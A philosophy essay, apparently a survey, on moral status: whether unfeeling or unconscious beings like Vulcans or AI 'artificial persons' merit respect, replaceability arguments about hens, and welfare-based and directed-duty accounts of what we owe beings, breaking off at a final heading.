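If Mogensen is right that beings without feelings, such as Vulcans, have no welfare, we can't explain why it is wrong to kill them by saying that death is bad for them. He appeals to their autonomy, which also helps explain why it is wrong to kill people. It is seriously wrong to kill a woman painlessly against her will, even if her life is so bad that living longer wouldn't benefit her overall. If killing her is wrong mainly because she has authority over her own life, the same explanation applies to Vulcans.

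We should be careful with this example, because it is hard to picture a Vulcan asking you to spare its life without imagining that it is afraid. The Vulcans in *Star Trek* have emotions that they have trained themselves to suppress. Someone who killed thousands of intelligent beings for the sake of a huckleberry would also seem deranged, and our horror at him may affect how we judge the act, as it did with the last man.

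Suppose a Vulcan has spent thirty years on a mathematical proof and is about halfway through. A vet could use its body to make a drug that would spare several hamsters a week of pain. The Vulcan understands this and calmly refuses. Many people would still think the vet ought to leave it alone. Now suppose the Vulcan has finished the proof, has no other plans and, after careful thought, agrees to be killed. The vet no longer seems to be doing anything wrong, or at least not to the Vulcan. If a cheerful young woman gave the same consent, there would still be a strong reason not to kill her, because she would lose many good years. We should expect this difference if the only reason not to kill the Vulcan comes from its authority over its own life.

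Chalmers instead thinks that being conscious is enough to make the Vulcans matter. Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone is enough, because of cases like the sea creature that experiences only a muffled tone. Chalmers suggests that beings with minimal consciousness, perhaps including ants, have minimal moral status, so he could say that Vulcans matter more because they are more conscious. But philosophers disagree about whether consciousness comes in degrees. Chalmers also defines a being with moral status as one whose welfare we need to take into account. If he means this strictly, he has to say that Vulcans have a welfare, perhaps because it is good for them to achieve their goals.

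Smithies suggests that Vulcans might matter only because other beings, who do have moral status, value them highly enough. The reason not to kill them would then be a third-party reason. Mogensen responds by supposing that no being with feelings values the Vulcans, and it still seems wrong to him to kill them for hamster treats. Smithies could reply that our reaction is a habit formed in a world where someone nearly always cares. Still, his suggestion has the odd result that a Vulcan would no longer have grounds to object to being killed once the only being who valued it had died.

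### What would we owe to Artemis?

Mogensen thinks that even if we agree to respect Artemis, it matters in practice whether things are good for her, because our reasons to *help* people depend heavily on their welfare. A stranger who asks you for money to buy food or medicine has some claim on you, but he has no such claim if he wants to give the money to his church, even if he cares about the church more than about eating. A being without a welfare would therefore have a strong claim to be left alone but a much weaker claim to our help.

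| Do we have a reason, for its own sake, to... | Dog | Ordinary adult | Artemis, if nothing is good or bad for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| relieve its pain? | Yes | Yes, unless she refuses | She has no pain |
| let it carry out its own plans? | Only so far as this is good for it | Yes, even when the plans are unwise | Yes |
| help with its projects? | Only so far as this is good for it | Mainly when her welfare is at stake | Little or none |
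| avoid killing it painlessly if it has agreed to die? | It can't agree | Yes, if she has good years ahead of her | No |

Suppose Artemis, who cannot be harmed, is trapped in a burning building and you could free her by opening a door. If only her welfare could give her a claim to your help, you would have no reason to open it for her sake, even though it would be seriously wrong to lock her in. This seems hard to accept. Kant thought beneficence meant sharing in other people's permissible aims, and on that view you should open the door because she aims to get out. Anyone who rejects Kant's view but would still open the door for her sake may implicitly believe that burning would be bad for her.

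### Does respect require consciousness?

Vulcans are conscious, but the description of Artemis leaves open whether she is. In *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, Garthoff draws much the same distinction as Quinn but extends respect only to conscious beings. In his terms, a being merits *concern* if its consciousness gives us reason to care about its well-being. Warm currents are in some sense good for hurricanes, but we owe hurricanes nothing. Garthoff thinks the best explanation is that hurricanes aren't conscious.

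On Garthoff's account, a rational being merits *respect* because it can give a worthwhile aim additional value by adopting it. His example is his own hobby, Scrabble. The game is worth taking up because it exercises memory and vocabulary. But once he has taken it up, it also makes sense for him to value success at it for its own sake, including peculiar skills like knowing all the words with a Q and no U. Chess might have been an equally good choice, but success at chess doesn't have this value for him because he didn't choose it. Garthoff argues that we have to recognize this power to give value in how we treat rational beings, and he believes that this rules out coercing or deceiving them.

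On this view, a dog merits concern and a person merits both concern and respect. A Vulcan would merit respect, but an unconscious Artemis would not. The Scrabble argument doesn't obviously support excluding Artemis, since an unconscious robot could take up a worthwhile hobby and devote itself to the details. Garthoff says that people settle much of what their well-being consists in when they adopt aims. If this is why their choices merit respect, a being without a welfare would merit no respect, and he would have to exclude the Vulcan too unless achieving its aims is good for it.

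Mogensen worries that respecting autonomy only in conscious beings would be a kind of prejudice. But he also considers whether an autonomous being would have to be conscious, in which case the question would never arise. On "global workspace" theories, the mind consists of many specialized systems, and information becomes conscious when it enters a central store that all of them can access. Artemis might need such a store to take account of all her reasons at once. On "higher-order" theories, a mental state is conscious if the mind represents it in the right way, for instance by having a thought about it. Artemis must be able to think about her own beliefs and desires in order to question them.

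Neither argument is conclusive. Artemis needs a single, coherent point of view, but her mind might not consist of specialized systems. Her thoughts about her desires might also be the wrong kind of representation to produce consciousness.

Mogensen finds another argument more promising. When you see snow in the garden, your belief that it has snowed is justified partly by what the experience is like. People with blindsight, who have no visual experience in part of their visual field, can often guess correctly what is there, but they don't seem justified in believing it the way you are. If perception can't justify beliefs without conscious experience, an unconscious Artemis couldn't form rational beliefs about her surroundings, and perhaps she couldn't really govern herself.

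However, if a blindsight patient had guessed correctly a thousand times and knew it, she would surely be justified in trusting her next guess. An unconscious robot with reliable sensors might be in a similar position. Mogensen would point out that the patient learns of her success through other conscious experiences, such as hearing the results from her doctor. The robot has no conscious experiences, so the comparison doesn't settle whether its beliefs could be justified.

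### Artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could have the same moral status as a human being without being conscious. They start from John Rawls's view that two "moral powers" make someone a full and equal member of a just society. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think engineers may soon be able to build AI systems with these powers, though they don't think that today's systems have them or that future systems will develop them by accident.

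Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could have a sense of justice without an inner life. They read Rawls's demand that citizens act *from* principles of justice, and not merely in line with them, as aimed at people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. A system that would keep to those terms even when it could gain by breaking them has the commitment that a stable society needs, whether or not it has any experiences. People could also test for this commitment more thoroughly than they can in human beings, by putting the system in many simulated situations, though a clever system might notice the test.

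It seems harder for an agent to have a conception of its own good if nothing can be good for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't accept that nothing can be good for an agent without feelings. They note that some theories of welfare don't require feelings, and that something might suit an agent by fitting its values and pursuits, even if the agent feels nothing. They also think that if an agent has settled what it wants from life, it would be paternalistic to tell it that it is wrong about its own good because it has no feelings. This last reply is weak, because people can be mistaken about their own good even when it would be rude or intrusive to tell them so.

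Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's main argument doesn't depend on this reply, because they hold that our claims to be treated as free and equal come from our ability to choose and revise our aims, not from our welfare. Rawls asked whether people had fair access to money, liberties and other resources that are useful for almost any aim, and didn't give them larger shares for wanting things more intensely. An unconscious system devoted to science could use such resources too. A claim to fair access goes well beyond the claim to be left alone that Mogensen gives to Artemis.

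Suppose that unconscious systems with both powers have worked beside us for years, kept to fair terms and helped to produce a surplus. We then deny them any share of it because they have no experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this would be deeply unfair, since the systems can do everything that fair cooperation requires. They also imagine an upgrade that gives one of the systems experience as dim as a shrimp's and changes nothing else. It would be strange if this alone turned it from the moral equivalent of a chair into our equal.

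The shrimp example is less decisive than it looks, because a small change can meet a condition that makes a great difference. A signature takes a second and can commit you to thirty years of mortgage payments. But we can explain why a signature matters, since it shows that you agreed. We would need a similar explanation of why a brief, faint experience unrelated to a system's aims should make that system our equal.

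Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively recommend that we accept the possibility of artificial persons and work out afresh what different kinds of persons would owe one another. They don't conclude that artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as people. For instance, a system that could copy itself a thousand times just before an election could hardly have a vote for every copy.

Their argument may still show less about moral patiency than they hope. Rawls wanted a conception of a citizen that people with very different philosophies could share, so he avoided taking sides on disputed questions about the mind. This may be a good reason for the law not to exclude an artificial system because of a disputed theory of consciousness. But a court may have good reason not to rule on whether people have souls, and its refusal to rule is not evidence about whether they do. Similarly,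 a state could give artificial workers a fair share of the surplus because people disagree about whether those workers matter for their own sakes, and this would not show that they do.

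## Does a being matter because its welfare matters, or the other way round?

Two people find a dog with a thorn in its paw. Both think there is a reason to pull it out for the dog's sake, not its owner's, but they may disagree about where that reason comes from. One thinks that pain is bad wherever it occurs, and that dogs matter because they can feel it. The other thinks that the dog itself matters, and that this is why its pain is worth relieving.

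In *On the Value of People and Animals*, Korsgaard finds these opposite explanations in the two main moral traditions of the modern period. Utilitarians start with the value of pleasure or satisfied desire, and hold that people and animals matter because their lives can contain it (the *welfare-first* view). Kantians start with the value of people, and in Korsgaard's own version animals too, and hold that pleasure matters because it matters to them (the *being-first* view). Both views give a reason to pull out the thorn, but the choice between them seems to matter more when one being dies and another takes its place.

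### Regan's cups

Regan objects that the welfare-first view leaves individuals with no value at all. He imagines a cup that can hold sweet or bitter liquid. We value the sweet liquid, not the cup. He argues that for a utilitarian, we are like the cup, only "receptacles" for the feelings of satisfaction that have value.

Regan thinks instead that each of us has *inherent value*, meaning value as an individual regardless of our usefulness to others. Everyone who has it has it equally, in his view, so Mother Teresa has no more of it than an unscrupulous used-car salesman. He thinks many animals have it too. In his 1983 book, he attributed it to every "subject of a life", roughly a being with beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of the future and a welfare of its own. He concludes that we may not treat such beings as resources.

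Regan's best-known example is his Aunt Bea, who is old, rich and sour but wants to go on living. He imagines that he will inherit her money and, to reduce his taxes, give a large sum to a children's hospital. If he and a corrupt doctor could kill her without getting caught, many children would benefit. Regan thinks a utilitarian would have to call this killing a duty.

Regan's Aunt Bea case is a good example against adding up benefits, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Someone could believe that she matters in her own right, that each child in the hospital does too, and that the children's needs outweigh hers. To rule this out, Regan also needs the claim that we may not trade one individual's inherent value for benefits to others. A person could also oppose killing her without appealing to inherent value, by saying that she has authority over her own life.

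Peter Singer himself had used the image of receptacles to describe one form of utilitarianism. In *Taking Life* (2011), published online by the National Humanities Center, he warns against taking it too seriously, because liquids can exist outside a cup but pleasures can't exist outside a conscious being. This is true, but Regan can reply that a view can recognize that pleasures need a conscious being without valuing that being. Similarly, a melody needs an instrument, but a listener may love the melody without caring which violin plays it.

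### Replacing a hen

Singer's *replaceability argument* shows what it might mean not to care which being has the welfare. Suppose a farmer has a hen with 10 units of good life ahead of her. He can kill her painlessly and rear another hen, who would not otherwise exist and will have 12 units.

| What the farmer does | First hen's remaining life | Second hen's life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares the first hen | 10 | She never exists | 10 |
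| Kills the first hen and rears the second | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Kills the first hen and leaves the pen empty | 0 | She never exists | 0 |
| Builds another pen and keeps both | 10 | 12 | 22 |

On the *total view*, we should maximize total welfare, including the welfare of beings we create. If there is room for only one hen, the farmer should replace the first. There was a reason not to kill her, since her life contained 10 units of good, but the second hen's life contains 12. The farmer therefore had a reason to keep a happy hen in the pen, but no further reason to keep that particular hen.

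It is hard to say who gains the extra 2 units. The first hen is dead, and if the farmer had spared her, the second would never have existed and so would not have been worse off. In *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, Delon distinguishes two readings of the claim that a new life makes up for an early death. One is that the animals themselves are better off with a short, happy life than with none. The other is that the new life is a benefit "for the world" that outweighs the harm to the animal that dies.

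The appeal to a short, happy life is weak. It may show that the farmer did the first hen a favor by rearing her, but it doesn't show that he may now kill her. Parents may not kill their daughter because she owes them her existence. So the argument relies on the benefit to the world, which leaves open why the hen should die for that benefit.

Singer says that even if the argument works, it doesn't justify factory farming, because the lives of animals on factory farms seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. He also points out that if creating happy life is good, it is presumably good to have as many happy beings as possible. The outcome in the last row of the table is then better than replacement, and the argument supports killing only where the farmer can't keep both hens.

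Singer did not think that persons, or other animals with a view of their own future, were replaceable in this way. On what he called the *debit view*, frustrating a being's preferences about its future is a loss that creating a new being doesn't cancel. Suppose an ape has 10 units of good life ahead and frustrating her preferences counts as a loss of 5. Replacing her with an ape who will have 12 units leaves a total of 7, so it would be better to spare her. But a replacement with 16 units would leave 11, which is better than sparing her. Singer accepts this kind of result in a reply to commentators on the National Humanities Center's site (2011). He claims only that an equally good replacement is not enough, and he doesn't rule out killing one being to make way for another with a much better life.

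The debit view therefore makes replacing self-conscious beings harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (Zuolo, 2016) argues that the distinction between conscious and self-conscious animals can't support Singer's conclusion. *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan, 2025) also rejects the debit view but holds that Singer was partly right. It argues on different grounds that some animals and some human beings are replaceable and that persons are not.

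Utilitarians can also resist by adopting the *prior-existence view*, which counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we do. The second hen's 12 units then don't count, so the farmer should spare the first hen. But if we ignore beings whose existence depends on our choice, we also seem to have no reason not to breed a hen who would be in constant agony.

*Against Animal Replaceability* instead restricts what counts as a consequence of killing. The new hen's life results from a sequence of actions, killing one hen and then rearing another, so the farmer can't use it to justify the killing taken alone. This seems to exclude too much. A surgeon's first cut only injures the patient, but the benefit of the whole operation surely helps to justify the cut.

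### A separate good for each individual

Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, thinks utilitarians can answer Regan while still counting total welfare. He first describes a utilitarian who just wants more pleasure and less pain in the world. When she relieves Bob's agony, her aim is to reduce the world's pain, and any good this does Bob is incidental. Chappell agrees that there is something perverse about her attitude. But a utilitarian can instead hold that pain is bad *because* it is bad for whoever feels it. If this second utilitarian came to believe that some pain was good for Bob in itself, she would no longer want to rid him of it for its own sake, whereas the first still would.

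This isn't enough to deal with replacement. The farmer could believe that each unit of welfare matters because it is good for some hen, and still not care which hen. Chappell illustrates this indifference with Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels no more torn than she would be choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

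Chappell thinks Connie makes a serious moral mistake. We are indifferent between two banknotes of equal value because we don't value either for itself, only the wealth it adds to. Similarly, if I am indifferent between a massage of my left foot and an equally pleasant one of my right, I probably value the pleasure and not the foot it comes from. Connie treats the two victims in the same way. She values only the total as an end, and sees the victims as interchangeable parts of it.

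Chappell proposes that utilitarians treat each individual's welfare as a separate final good. We should then want my happiness, yours, Bob's and Sally's each for itself, rather than wanting a single good called "the general happiness". A utilitarian who accepted this and could save only one of two people would feel torn, because saving one would not make up for losing the other. She would still save whichever person stood to gain more.

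On this version of utilitarianism, the first hen's death is a loss even if the farmer replaces her. If you invest $5 and get $10 back, you have nothing to regret, because all you wanted was money. But the farmer who rears the second hen has given up one good of size 10 for a different good of size 12, and the lost 10 remains regrettable for the first hen's sake. So the farmer had a reason to spare that hen in particular, not just a reason to keep the same number of hens.

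The reason to rear the second hen is of a different kind, because if the farmer doesn't rear her, there is no hen for whose sake he should have done so. Chappell accepts that our concern for merely possible people must be impersonal, and suggests that we might want a happy child to exist "for the sake of the world, perhaps". He leaves open whether we should favor beings who already exist. If we shouldn't favor them, the farmer ought to kill the first hen, though with regret.

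Regan would not think this helps the hen or Aunt Bea much. Chappell suggests that death is worse when it cuts short someone's plans and projects, which could make it wrong to replace a person with a slightly happier one. But a hen has few projects. Chappell claims only that utilitarians needn't regard individuals as interchangeable, and he admits that critics may still think the theory recommends the wrong acts.

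*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) reports Seth Lazar's objection that Chappell is attacking a straw man. Lazar argues that total welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so anyone who values the total for itself must also value each person's welfare for itself. But this doesn't follow. My savings are just the bills in my drawer taken together, and I can care about the savings without minding if someone swaps one bill for another of the same value.

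A harder question for Chappell is why utilitarians should divide welfare by individuals rather than by days or, like the massages, by feet. He allows that someone might treat a person's welfare at each moment as a separate good, but takes no side on this. Welfare is already divided by individuals in one sense, since it is always good *for* somebody. But the money in people's bank accounts is divided in the same way, and a treasurer who wants the country to be rich may not care whose money it is. The obvious reason to care separately about Bob's welfare and Sally's is that Bob and Sally each matter. If Chappell accepts that reason, he has moved a long way towards the being-first view.

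Korsgaard reaches a stronger conclusion about replacement. If I give up a small pleasure today for a greater one tomorrow, the greater one compensates me. If someone sacrifices my pleasure for yours, nobody is compensated, since I get nothing back and you gave nothing up. She concludes that what is good for one being is never a substitute for what is good for another. This explains why the first hen has lost something that nobody gives back. But a doctor with one dose of medicine may give it to the patient it will help most, even though this doesn't compensate the other patient. To show that the farmer must spare the hen, we need a reason why killing her differs from failing to help her, and the being-first view doesn't supply one by itself.

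### Wanting something for someone's sake

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) develops the being-first view by asking what it is to want good things for someone. John Stuart Mill thought a miser could come to want money for its own sake because he had long associated it with the things it buys. Darwall suggests that a person could come to want somebody's welfare in a similar way, without caring about them. If things went badly for them, he would be disappointed, as the miser is when he loses money, whereas someone who cared would be sad on their behalf.

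Darwall uses this difference to define welfare. What is good for someone is what we *should* want for her insofar as we care about her, which needn't be what she wants for herself. When a child is small, his refusal to eat broccoli may matter to his parents only as a sign of what would upset him or do him good. Once he has grown up, they also have to respect his choices, but Darwall defines welfare in terms of care, not respect.

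Darwall supports the definition with the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of the novelist's friends could agree on all the other facts but disagree about whether this illusion is good for him. Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about whether someone who cared for the novelist ought to want him to have it.

Darwall also considers a depressed man who would enjoy an evening with friends but stays in bed. The man agrees that going out would be better for him but asks why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring about. Darwall thinks the man is wrong about his worth but isn't contradicting himself. If the man weren't worth caring about, his welfare would not give anyone a reason to act. So facts about a person's welfare give reasons because the person is worth caring about.

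This last claim doesn't depend on the definition. A hedonist could define the depressed man's welfare as the balance of pleasure over pain in his life and still say that it matters only because he matters. So we should consider the two claims separately.

### Is Darwall's definition circular?

Darwall defines what is good for someone as what we should want for her if we care about her. This is circular if caring about her means wanting what is good for her. Darwall replies that he doesn't need to define care. He thinks psychologists have found that people have a distinct capacity for sympathetic concern, and that we can refer to it without defining it, as people could refer to water before they knew any chemistry.

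This avoids the obvious circularity, but we may still need the concept of welfare to apply the definition. Suppose a mother who cares about her son wants him to testify against a gang because it is right, although it will put him in danger. She wants this for him, and wanting it may be part of being a good mother. Darwall can say that she doesn't want it for *his* sake in the relevant sense, but the natural way to explain that sense is that she isn't thinking of what is good for him. Rosati has also argued that the theory doesn't really give an analysis of welfare.

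The same difficulty comes up when we ask what it makes sense to care about. Darwall says that if we can sensibly care about a species without sentience, or about a natural place, for its own sake, then it has a welfare. Many people care about a river and want it to run clean. On his definition, running clean would be good for the river if their care made sense. Someone who doubts this will probably say that it doesn't make sense to care about a river for its own sake because nothing is good or bad for it. Darwall can't use this explanation, since he explains "good for" in terms of care.

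None of this shows that the definition is false, but the definition helps us less than we might have hoped in deciding what has a welfare.

### Would your good matter if you didn't?

Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, accepts Darwall's definition and concludes that "what's good for you wouldn't matter if you didn't matter." He was beginning a year of chemotherapy when he heard a fellow philosopher defend smoking on the grounds that its pleasures could make up for an early death. Velleman came to think he had been offended by the assumption that only harms and benefits were at stake.

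Velleman compares a person's good to what is good for a purpose. A sharp knife is good for carving, but this gives nobody a reason to sharpen one unless the carving is worth doing. He also argues that a person's value can't just be value *for* someone. If I mattered only because I was good for you, we would have to ask why you mattered, and so on until we reached someone whose value didn't depend on being good for anyone. Velleman thinks we may as well say that the person we started with has this kind of value.

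A defender of the welfare-first view can say that relief from agony is good, and that its value doesn't depend on the value of the person who gets it. Velleman's argument against her relies on the comparison with purposes, which she will say doesn't fit agony well. A blunt knife stops mattering if nobody wants to carve, but it is much harder to imagine a being whose agony is bad for it and doesn't matter at all.

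The oak may be such a case, though it doesn't involve agony. Velleman's structure lets philosophers who accept the consciousness condition say that the oak's good doesn't matter because the oak itself doesn't matter. But if their only explanation for why the oak doesn't matter is that it isn't conscious, they still face the charge of prejudice.

Korsgaard holds that animals matter simply because things can be good or bad for them. This need not be circular either, even if a dog's welfare matters because the dog does. The dog's *capacity* for welfare could make it matter, and the fact that it matters could then give weight to each of its pleasures and pains. Similarly, a club might admit anyone who can write, and then take members' letters seriously because they come from members.

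Velleman also claims that a person's good can't outweigh the value of the person, any more than a means can outweigh the end it serves. He concludes that it is wrong for someone to end his life merely to gain benefits or avoid harms, though he allows that death may be justified when unbearable pain has destroyed a person's rational agency. *Suicide and the End of Persons* (2006), Chappell's post about a talk by Velleman, replies that it makes little sense to separate a person from his interests like this. A vet who puts down a dying dog in great pain acts out of concern for the dog and isn't trading the dog for its comfort. So even if a being's good matters only because the being does, caring about the being can mean giving more weight to its good than to its continued existence.

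### What about dogs?

Velleman argues that the value that makes a person worth caring about is what Kant called dignity, which people have because they are rational. If this were the only value that could make anyone's welfare matter, a dog's pain would give us no reason to help the dog. Velleman admits in a note that he is making a leap when he claims that we appreciate the same thing in someone when we care about her as when we respect her. He defends this claim elsewhere.

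Korsgaard avoids excluding the dog by holding that it has dignity too. She also thinks that dignity can't be compared, so nobody can have more of it than anyone else, and it makes no sense to say that people are more important than animals. Regan similarly holds that all who have inherent value have it equally. Anyone who thinks there is more reason to save a woman than a hen could still explain this as Harman does, by saying that the woman would lose much more.

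The other way is to give up Velleman's leap and keep Darwall's distinction. On this view, the dog is worth caring about, so what is good for it gives us reasons, even though we don't owe its choices the respect we owe an adult's. This leaves room for beings whose welfare counts although they lack the special value of persons. It also fits what most of us think about toddlers, since a parent who makes a two-year-old eat broccoli he dislikes doesn't care about him any less.

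### Do Kantians need the value of humanity?

In *The Unity of the Moral Domain*, Fix argues that our capacity to act on reasons directly makes us moral patients. Many Kantians hold instead that this capacity gives us a special value, and that the value makes us moral patients. Fix thinks explaining moral patiency doesn't require this value. The Kantians who appeal to it disagree about what sort of value it is, for instance about whether people are simply valuable or valuable *for* someone.

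Fix starts from the idea that morality exists to let individuals live without undue interference from one another. Every animal has a will, by which he means a capacity to act, and a human will includes the capacity to understand one's own reasons. He thinks that if he shut you and his cat in a closet all day while he went climbing, he would wrong you both on the same grounds, by stopping you from living your lives. But lying would interfere only with your will, not the cat's. This difference between the two wills explains why we owe people some things that we don't owe cats.

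Fix then asks what a special value could add. If you and the cat have the same value, that value can't explain why I owe you honesty and not the cat. If we explain this by your different wills, he argues, those wills can also explain why I owe either of you anything. And if your different wills give you different values, the values seem to add nothing to what the wills already explain. He concludes that "the value of humanity" is at best a name for our being moral patients, not the reason we are.

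A Kantian who believes in the value of humanity can reply that interference isn't always a wrong. A dam interferes with a river, and a locked gate interferes with a robotic lawnmower. Fix would say that neither has a will. But we can still ask why frustrating a will matters, and it is reasonable to answer that the one who has it matters. Fix starts from the premise that morality is about protecting independence, and he accepts that if morality were about securing what is good, moral patients would need to have value. So his argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't share that premise.

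His account also has trouble with pain. Suppose an old dog can no longer stand and has a day to live, and an injection would make that day comfortable. The injection wouldn't help the dog do anything, and withholding it wouldn't stop the dog from doing anything. Fix focuses on duties not to interfere, and thinks we have duties to help because helping protects or promotes independence. That would explain why we should free a dog from a trap, but the reason to give this dog the injection seems to be just that the dog is in pain.

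## Is being owed good treatment more than having one's welfare counted?

Nearly everyone would agree that it is wrong to leave a dying dog in pain when an injection would make its last day comfortable. It is a further question whether withholding the injection *wrongs the dog*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights gives the example of a rich man who gives nothing to charity. He may act wrongly, but he didn't owe the money to anyone in particular. If he breaks a promise to drive his sister to the airport, he wrongs her, because he owed her the lift. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone in particular a directed duty.

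A being's welfare could count in our decisions without our owing the being anything. On the utilitarian reading of moral status, a being has moral status if its interests count toward the total. On the other reading, reasons to act for the being's sake can conflict with producing the best total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status explains that, on this second reading, anyone who acts against these reasons without justification, or fails to give them their proper weight, also wrongs the being.

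Suppose a laboratory can spare each of a hundred dogs 10 units of pain by causing another dog 200 units. The experiment would prevent 1,000 units of pain and cause 200. If utilitarians are right and nothing else is at stake, the laboratory should go ahead, and the dog it hurts has received everything its moral status requires, because its pain counted in full. If being owed good treatment is more than having one's welfare counted, there is a further reason not to hurt this dog, besides the 200 units of pain already counted, though other reasons may still outweigh it.

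Utilitarians could say that they too owe the dog something, namely a proper place in the calculation. A voter on the losing side has no complaint if officials counted her vote, but she does if they threw it away, even if it would have made no difference. If the dog is like the voter, a laboratory that forgets to count the dog's pain wrongs the dog even when the experiment was for the best. Utilitarians will find this hard to explain, since the oversight made nobody worse off. Jonker's *In Defense of Directed Duties* (2017) notes that philosophers who judge acts by their results tend to defend talk of directed duties, if at all, as a useful habit. That may be a reason to train scientists to count every dog's pain, but it doesn't give the overlooked dog a complaint.

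### What does being owed something add?

Suppose you promise your sister a lift and then oversleep. Your neighbour may think badly of you, but your sister can complain on her own behalf. You should apologize to her and probably pay for her taxi, and only she can forgive you. If she had told you the night before not to bother, you would have had no duty to get up.

Complaint, apology, redress and waiver don't follow just from the fact that your sister's welfare counts. Suppose you had stopped to help a stranger whose car was on fire, instead of oversleeping. You would have done the right thing, and you might have given your sister's interests exactly the weight they deserved. You would still owe her an explanation, and many people would offer her the taxi fare.

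Jonker explains the apology by saying that when you break a duty to someone, you injure her both by setting back her interests and by failing to recognize them. Paying for the taxi makes up for the expense, and the apology gives her the recognition. She also decides for herself how much the loss matters in her life, and you acknowledge this by asking her to forgive you. Jonker concludes that we have no reason to think we owe moral duties to anything that has no interest in recognition. This rules out companies, though we can owe them legal duties, such as paying their bills.

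It may also rule out many animals. A dog can mind being ignored, but a hen probably doesn't care whether the farmer takes her interests seriously. She does mind the cramped cage. If the farmer wrongs her by keeping her in it, the explanation must be simpler than a failure of recognition, and the obvious one is that the cage is bad for her.

### Raz's interest theory

Raz's well-known account in *The Nature of Rights* (1988) uses a being's welfare to explain what others owe it. Philosophers usually hold that if you have a right to something from me, I owe it to you, so a theory of rights is also a theory of directed duties. On Raz's definition, someone has a right if she is capable of having rights and, other things being equal, an aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to be under a duty. For example, your interest in not getting hurt is enough to give everyone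 a duty not to assault you. It would be kind to buy a stranger an ice cream he would enjoy, but his interest in it is too slight to give you a duty, so he has no right to it.

Raz thinks that only beings whose well-being has *ultimate* value can have rights, except for "artificial persons" such as companies. He describes a man whose life is richer because of his attachment to his dog. The dog isn't just a means to the man's comfort, since a tranquillizer could provide that. But if its well-being matters only because it contributes to the man's, the dog has no rights, even if we have duties to look after it. People who think the dog's well-being matters in the same way as the man's can accept that it has rights.

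On this theory, a being doesn't have to speak, reason or keep promises to be owed something. That is a considerable advantage if we think that torturing a baby wrongs the baby. But the theory may still be close to the utilitarian reading of moral status. Raz thinks that conflicting considerations can outweigh an interest, and even prevent it from giving anyone a duty. Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that rights based on interests are best understood as goals, which may or may not give other people specific duties. If she is correct, saying that the dog in the laboratory has a right not to suffer may mean only that it is important to avoid its suffering.

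### The son, his mother and the journalist

In a 1955 paper, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a man who promises another man that he will look after the other man's mother. The mother benefits if he keeps the promise, but he owes it to her son. According to Pomona College's notes on the paper, Hart used the case to argue against the theory that a duty is owed to whoever would benefit from it. He also believed that babies and animals can benefit from our duties without having any rights.

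Raz can explain why the son has a right. He thinks we all have an interest in people keeping their promises to us, because we have an interest in being able to form special bonds with others. The son has this interest even if he gains nothing from his mother's care. The son can also end the bond by releasing the man from his promise.

Raz has a harder time explaining why the mother doesn't also have a right to the care. She is the one who will go hungry if the man stays at home, so her interest seems weightier than her son's. One answer is that she does have a right, but a different one. Jonker points out in *Contractualist Justification and the Direction of a Duty* that if I lead someone to rely on my keeping a promise to somebody else, I may owe it to both of them to keep it. Another answer, suggested by Nicolas Cornell, is that we can wrong people to whom we owed nothing. In his example,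 someone overhears a lie meant for another person, acts on it and comes to harm. The liar owed honesty only to the person he was talking to, but Cornell thinks he wrongs the eavesdropper too.

Suppose the promise was to feed the son's dog, and the man leaves it without food for a week. He has broken his word to the son, but it would be strange to think he has wronged only the son. Any wrong to the dog can't come from its relying on the promise, since it knew nothing about it. So Hart's case is good evidence that a promise is owed to the person who receives it, but much weaker evidence that we owe nothing to beings who can't receive promises.

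Raz himself raises the opposite problem, in which one person's right rests on the good of others. Journalists have a right to protect their sources because they have an interest in collecting information, but we think this interest is worth protecting only because the public needs it. Frances Kamm objects that if the interests of others are the reason for protecting the journalist, then "his interest is not sufficient to give rise to the duty". The journalist would then have no right on Raz's definition.

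Raz could reply that the journalist's interest is sufficient once we consider how useful it is to the public. He allows that an argument from someone's interest to a right can include further premises about why that interest is important. But in this case, those premises seem to provide nearly all the justification. If newspapers published nothing worth knowing, a reporter's wish to keep a name secret would hardly justify letting him defy a court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which parents have a right to receive child benefit from the state, although only the children's interests could be important enough to give the state a duty to pay.

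*Whose Freedom of the Press Is It Anyway?* (2025) argues that press freedom is a right of the public, and that the press mainly has duties. Cruft (2022), in *Journalism and Press Freedom as Human Rights*, accepts that journalists have rights but denies that they hold them for their own sakes. In his view, these rights come from the public's rights to education about current affairs, to legitimate government and to a say in politics. Journalists are like doctors, who need certain protections to do a job that serves other people.

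Another response is to drop the requirement that an interest justify the duty. On Matthew Kramer's version of the interest theory, a duty has to do something for the right-holder that is typically good for someone of that kind, but the duty can exist for other reasons. Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, builds on Kramer's test that you have a right only if a breach of the duty would involve something typically bad for you. A journalist passes this test because it is typically bad for him if a court makes him betray a source. But on this version, knowing that we owe someone a duty doesn't tell us whether the duty exists for her sake.

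On either version, owing something to an entity does not make it a moral patient unless we owe it for the entity's own sake. You can owe a company money, and the company can sue you for it, demand interest or write off the debt. But Cruft thinks a company's good matters only so far as serving it serves people, and most of us would think the same about the profitable bakery whose owners decide to retire.

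### Jonker's generic interests

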